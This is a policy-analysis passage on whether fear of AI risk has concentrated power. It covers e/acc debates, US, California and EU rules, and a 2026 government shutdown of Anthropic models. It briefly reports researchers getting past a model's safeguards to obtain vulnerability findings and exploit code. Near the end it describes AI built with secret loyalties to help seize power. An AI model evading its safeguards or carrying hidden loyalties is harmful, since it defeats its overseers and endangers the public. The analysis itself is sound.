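People commented on Leahy's manner as much as on his arguments. The note-taker, who thought AI could one day become an existential threat but was closer to e/acc in practice, accused Leahy of pushing every value Verdon mentioned to an absurd extreme and called his behavior "seriously embarrassing to the AI safety movement". One commenter thought Leahy was right about everything and Verdon was evasive, but objected to a thought experiment about a headshot, which could sound like a veiled threat. Another thought Verdon's arguments were bad but that he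 won because he was better at this kind of fight.

### Runaway AI and a third position

Liron Shapira, another safety advocate, debated Verdon on a Twitter Space in September 2023 and released the recording in December 2025 on his show, Doom Debates. They began with "foom", the idea that an AI could improve itself so fast that nobody could keep up. In Shapira's summary, e/acc supporters dismiss AI doom because it would be an exception to their rule that accelerating a new technology is always the best bet for humanity, and he thinks superintelligence is such an exception.

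Foom would also ruin Verdon's plan for dividing power. If one system could race ahead in weeks, its owner, or the AI itself, would have the dominance he fears, however equal everyone had been at the start. Verdon told Fridman that he expected steady exponential growth instead, and argued that a single central intelligence could never absorb enough information to run everything. But an AI wouldn't need to run everything to overpower its rivals.

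Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, takes both dangers seriously. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he agreed with e/acc that most technology does enormous good and that delaying it costs lives, but he thought AI was different because it could replace humans as the most capable beings on Earth. He also shared Verdon's fear of concentrated power. In nine polls he ran on Twitter, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting a single group monopolize it. The respondents were not a representative sample, but the result shows that fear of concentrated power can also be a reason to slow down.

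Buterin calls his program d/acc, where the "d" stands for "defensive", "decentralized" or "differential", among other things. He wants people to speed up technologies that help them protect themselves without handing control to an authority. Examples include vaccines, air filters that remove viruses and software that is much harder to hack. If these advance faster than the means of attack, a society can become safer without becoming more centralized.

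In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he also described an emergency measure in case liability rules proved too weak. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all approved their continued use each week. Each approval would apply to every chip in the world, so the bodies could not shut down a rival's chips while leaving an ally's running. Any one body could stop all the chips, but none could seize the computing power for itself. This addresses Verdon's objection better than a single world regulator would, although it relies on governments accepting the scheme and on nobody making chips that work without approval.

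### Attack and defense

Whether Verdon's alternative is safe depends on what happens when attackers and defenders both have powerful AI. Verdon describes their contest as "a cat and mouse game" and says the answer to a harmful AI is a better AI that strengthens the harmful one's potential targets. But even if both sides have equal AI, attackers may be able to do more harm than defenders can prevent. Rough equality also won't deter an attacker who is willing to die, though it can deter a government that fears retaliation.

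Verdon's case is strongest in software. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that easier ways of finding security flaws might help attackers at first and defenders later. A program contains a limited number of flaws. If both sides can search only a little, an attacker has a good chance of finding one that the defender missed, but if both can search thoroughly, the defender can find and fix nearly all of them, perhaps before releasing the program. Programs already in use remain vulnerable until a fix reaches everyone's machines, because attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong.

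Biology looks much worse for defenders. A commenter on the LessWrong notes contrasted machine guns with an engineered virus. A large government can have a hundred guns for every one that a private citizen buys. But making RNA is cheap, whereas treating each person it infects takes scarce staff and equipment and often fails. Vaccines and clean air would narrow the gap, but a vaccine takes months to test and produce, and new ventilation has to go into millions of buildings. Someone could therefore consistently agree with Verdon about publishing an AI that finds software flaws and with Leahy about one that can design a virus, but a single general-purpose model may be able to do both.

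## Has concern about AI risk concentrated power so far?

Some laws and orders that respond to fear of AI have given officials or large companies more say over who builds it, as we would expect if the fear served as a pretext for centralized control. But they have done so less than Verdon suggests, and the measures that best fit his description are still proposals. Large AI companies have also fought several of the rules they supposedly want.

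### Registering GPUs

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon cited as an example an executive order that President Joe Biden had signed two months earlier. Verdon said it treated open-source language models as dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses) that the government should control. He also said everybody would have to "register their GPU", the type of chip that trains and runs most AI. He feared the extra trouble would deter hackers who might later have made important discoveries, including some about safety.

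*Executive Order 14110* (2023) set reporting thresholds far above anything a hobbyist could reach. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They also had to describe their security measures and share the results of safety tests. Anyone who owned a computing cluster in one data center that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and total computing power.

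Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a reportable cluster needed about 100,000 of them, which would have cost $3 billion at $30,000 each. Verdon told Fridman that he had started building in his parents' home with about $100,000 worth of GPUs, which would buy three or four H100s.

Verdon's complaint is more reasonable as a worry about the future. The Commerce Department could change the thresholds, and computing power gets cheaper every year. If chips became 10,000 times more efficient, as he hopes Extropic's will, a reportable cluster might need only about seven kilowatts, roughly what a home car charger draws. He also had reason to be suspicious of who influenced the order. Politico reported in December 2023 that the think tank RAND had played a key part in drafting it, after receiving more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy,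 a funder close to effective altruism.

But the order only required companies to report what they were doing, not to get permission for it. Nor did it put open-weight models under government control. It asked for advice about them, and the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA (2024), favored keeping them widely available. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compared restricting the models, monitoring them and promoting openness, and chose monitoring. The agency left room for restrictions if the evidence changed. It also warned that evidence of a danger might appear only after models with the dangerous ability were already out, a problem that worries safety advocates.

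The order lasted less than 15 months. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024 with support from the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to a catastrophe.

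OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. So did Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm co-founded by Marc Andreessen, who had adopted the e/acc label. Anthropic at first asked for changes, and Wiener accepted several of them, which weakened the state's role by dropping a proposed new state agency and narrowing the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

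The bill could still have concentrated power in one respect. A developer would have remained responsible for many cheaply modified versions of its model, even if strangers had made them. Companies can watch for misuse of a model on their own servers but not after releasing its weights, so the bill gave them a reason to keep the weights private. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was almost the reverse of Verdon's. He thought covering only the largest and most expensive models would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones could also be dangerous.

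A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a much milder bill by Wiener. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. All developers of models that large, whatever their revenue, must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, but the state cannot block a model's release. The law also starts planning for a public computing cluster, which would give researchers and start-ups access to machines they could not afford.

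Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies meet the state's requirements by following federal or European rules, and trade groups for large technology companies lobbied against the bill. A critic of Anthropic could point out that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group whose report shaped SB 53, is joining the company as chief global affairs officer, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This shows how small the circle of people who write and follow these rules is, but it does not show that he favored Anthropic when he wrote the report.

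European regulators have more power than Californian ones. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had extra duties since August 2025. A model falls into this group by default if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw such a model and can fine one that refuses. The extra duties also apply to open-weight models above the threshold.

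### How Fable went offline

The most forceful American intervention in AI came from an administration that had promised to deregulate it, and began with a dispute about military use. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* says that on 27 February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain threat and barred it from government contracts. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

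On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyberdefense. Three days later, the government directed the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic later said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

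Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026) noted that the directive gave no details of the security concern. Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026) said officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards. By Anthropic's account, a report from Amazon researchers prompted the directive. They had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then ran the same tests on older and weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and all the models it tried could write the same demonstration.

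Those results come from a company with a strong interest in getting its product back. Officials may also have worried that a trick that unlocked something harmless would soon unlock something worse. Yet Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, noted that when the Commerce Department reversed its decision, it had still not explained it.

The department restored access to Mythos for more than a hundred companies and some government agencies on 26 June, and lifted the remaining controls four days later. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the change to Anthropic's security commitments. The company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic also promised officials early access to future models, staff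 to help test them and computing power for government research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

Verdon spoke to Manifold while the models were offline, and he cited the affair as proof that concentrated AI attracts people who want power over it. He said Anthropic had "lost control of their own model", which had been used in war against the company's wishes and was now unavailable to its other customers. He argued that the dispute would not have happened if OpenAI and xAI had owned models as capable as Mythos. He also thought Anthropic had caused it by obsessing over cybersecurity.

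His account conflates the February dispute over military use with the June directive. In June the government switched the models off but did not take them over, based on findings that, if Anthropic's tests are right, didn't depend on any special training in hacking. More rivals would have given customers alternatives, but officials could have sent each rival the same letter. The affair supports his case for open weights better than his case for more large labs, because no government can switch off copies that people have already downloaded.

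The directive also undercuts Verdon's view of where the danger comes from. As the digital agency Digital Applied (2026) explained, the Commerce Department used existing export-control law, which lets it tell an individual company that it needs a license. Safety advocates did not need to get a new law passed. Ten days before the directive, Trump had signed an executive order that, according to the Congressional Research Service, expanded voluntary oversight of advanced models but stopped short of licensing. Verdon told Manifold that he was aligned with this administration and thought its AI policy had been good so far.

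Even so, officials had invoked a danger from AI and gained more control. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, although no law required the model to be approved.

The settlement may also help the large companies. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a standard for judging the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. It would score how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. This is a sensible way to avoid another shutdown over a minor flaw. But Anthropic also wants rules like these to become binding on all frontier developers, and smaller competitors would then have to meet a standard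 drafted by their largest rivals.

### Proposals that would go further

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty that closely matches what Verdon fears. The United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's order. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a facility that inspectors could monitor. The treaty would restrict research that makes AI more capable, and its members could use force against a country that built dangerous AI anyway.

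Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars, so the rules would apply to universities and small companies as well as large ones. Verdon exaggerated when he told Manifold that control would have to extend to all computing power, but he was right that some safety advocates want to close off lines of research. The institute argues that if superintelligence would kill everyone, it makes no difference who builds it. No government has adopted the treaty.

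Amodei opposes a general pause, and his plan would leave the companies in business. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators stationed inside the labs. The government could block training runs it judged too risky, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

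David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown. It is reasonable to suspect a cartel when rivals agree that everyone should produce more slowly. The charge comes from both ends of American politics. A week after Anthropic's record-setting sale of shares to the public, Wilcox (2026) accused the company of stoking fear to rig the industry's rules in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, a column for the conservative Blaze Media. Stoller (2026), a critic of monopolies, argued in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it was a more immediate danger than the machines.

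In October, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replied to such critics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He argued that the companies' leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies to protect, and that experts with no ties to those companies are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

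Alexander makes a good case that the fear is sincere, but he does not settle how Amodei's plan would affect competition, which depends on its details. Assessments and resident evaluators cost about the same whether a lab has a thousand customers or a billion, so they would burden a small lab more. The compulsory wait, however, would apply to the leaders and give others time to catch up. The power to block training worries both the leading developers and those following them, because officials could use it as abruptly as they used export controls in June. Anthropic objected to the June directive on the grounds that the government should be able to block unsafe releases only through a fair and transparent legal process.

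Other campaigners want to stop the leading companies from developing more advanced models. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block that work. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders. It's hard to see the suit as a plot by these companies, since they are the defendants. A victory might even spread power more widely by holding them back while everyone else continued.

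| Measure | Who sought it | Who gains power | Who bears the burden | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | White House, with advice from RAND | Commerce Department | Largest developers and data centers | Revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047 | Wiener and safety groups | California's attorney general | Developers of models costing over $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Wiener; Anthropic endorsed it | California officials, who receive reports | Frontier developers, above all the large ones | Enacted September 2025 |
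| EU AI Act, rules for the largest models | EU institutions | European Commission | Developers above 10²⁵ operations | Enacted |
| Fable and Mythos controls | Trump administration | Commerce Department | Anthropic and its customers | Lifted June 2026 |
| Draft treaty | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | International inspectors and member states | Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or equivalent | Proposed |
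| Amodei's plan | Amodei | US government | Frontier labs | Proposed |
| Suit to halt frontier AI | Public Citizen and other nonprofits | California courts | Five leading developers | Pending |

### Concentration without safety rules

Much of the concentration that Verdon dislikes came from economics. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML already dominated their parts of the chip supply chain when Biden signed his order. Only ASML could make the machines needed for the most advanced chips, because the technology had taken decades and billions of dollars to develop. Most companies also couldn't afford to train a leading model. Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AI was tending toward centralization because of how developers concentrated computing power and gathered data. He expected a correction as intelligence moved closer to where people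 use it.

Governments have also added to this concentration for their own reasons. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to limit China's military power. Amodei and some other safety advocates have argued for tighter restrictions. The restrictions are probably the clearest case of an enacted policy that keeps computing power in fewer hands and has support from people who fear AI, although rivalry with China would very likely have produced them without that support.

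No safety rule in the United States has stopped companies from publishing strong open-weight models, and developers in other countries publish them too. France's Mistral released a trillion-parameter model in late October 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and a month later it led the open-weight models in a ranking cited in Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Anyone with suitable hardware can now run a model not far behind the best, as Verdon hoped. But only a well-funded company can train one, so open weights have spread the use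 of AI much more than the ability to create it.

Some safety researchers share Verdon's fear of concentrated power and have studied it in more detail than he has. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought described how a few people could use AI to seize control of a country. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order, but AI could replace them with systems that always obey. A company's leaders could also build secret loyalties into a model before the army or the civil service adopted it, or keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

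The Forethought researchers want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities with several independent groups. Verdon could accept sharing capabilities without changing his views. The checks for hidden loyalties are harder for him to accept, because an outsider can inspect a secretive company's models only if the company agrees or somebody has the authority to force it.
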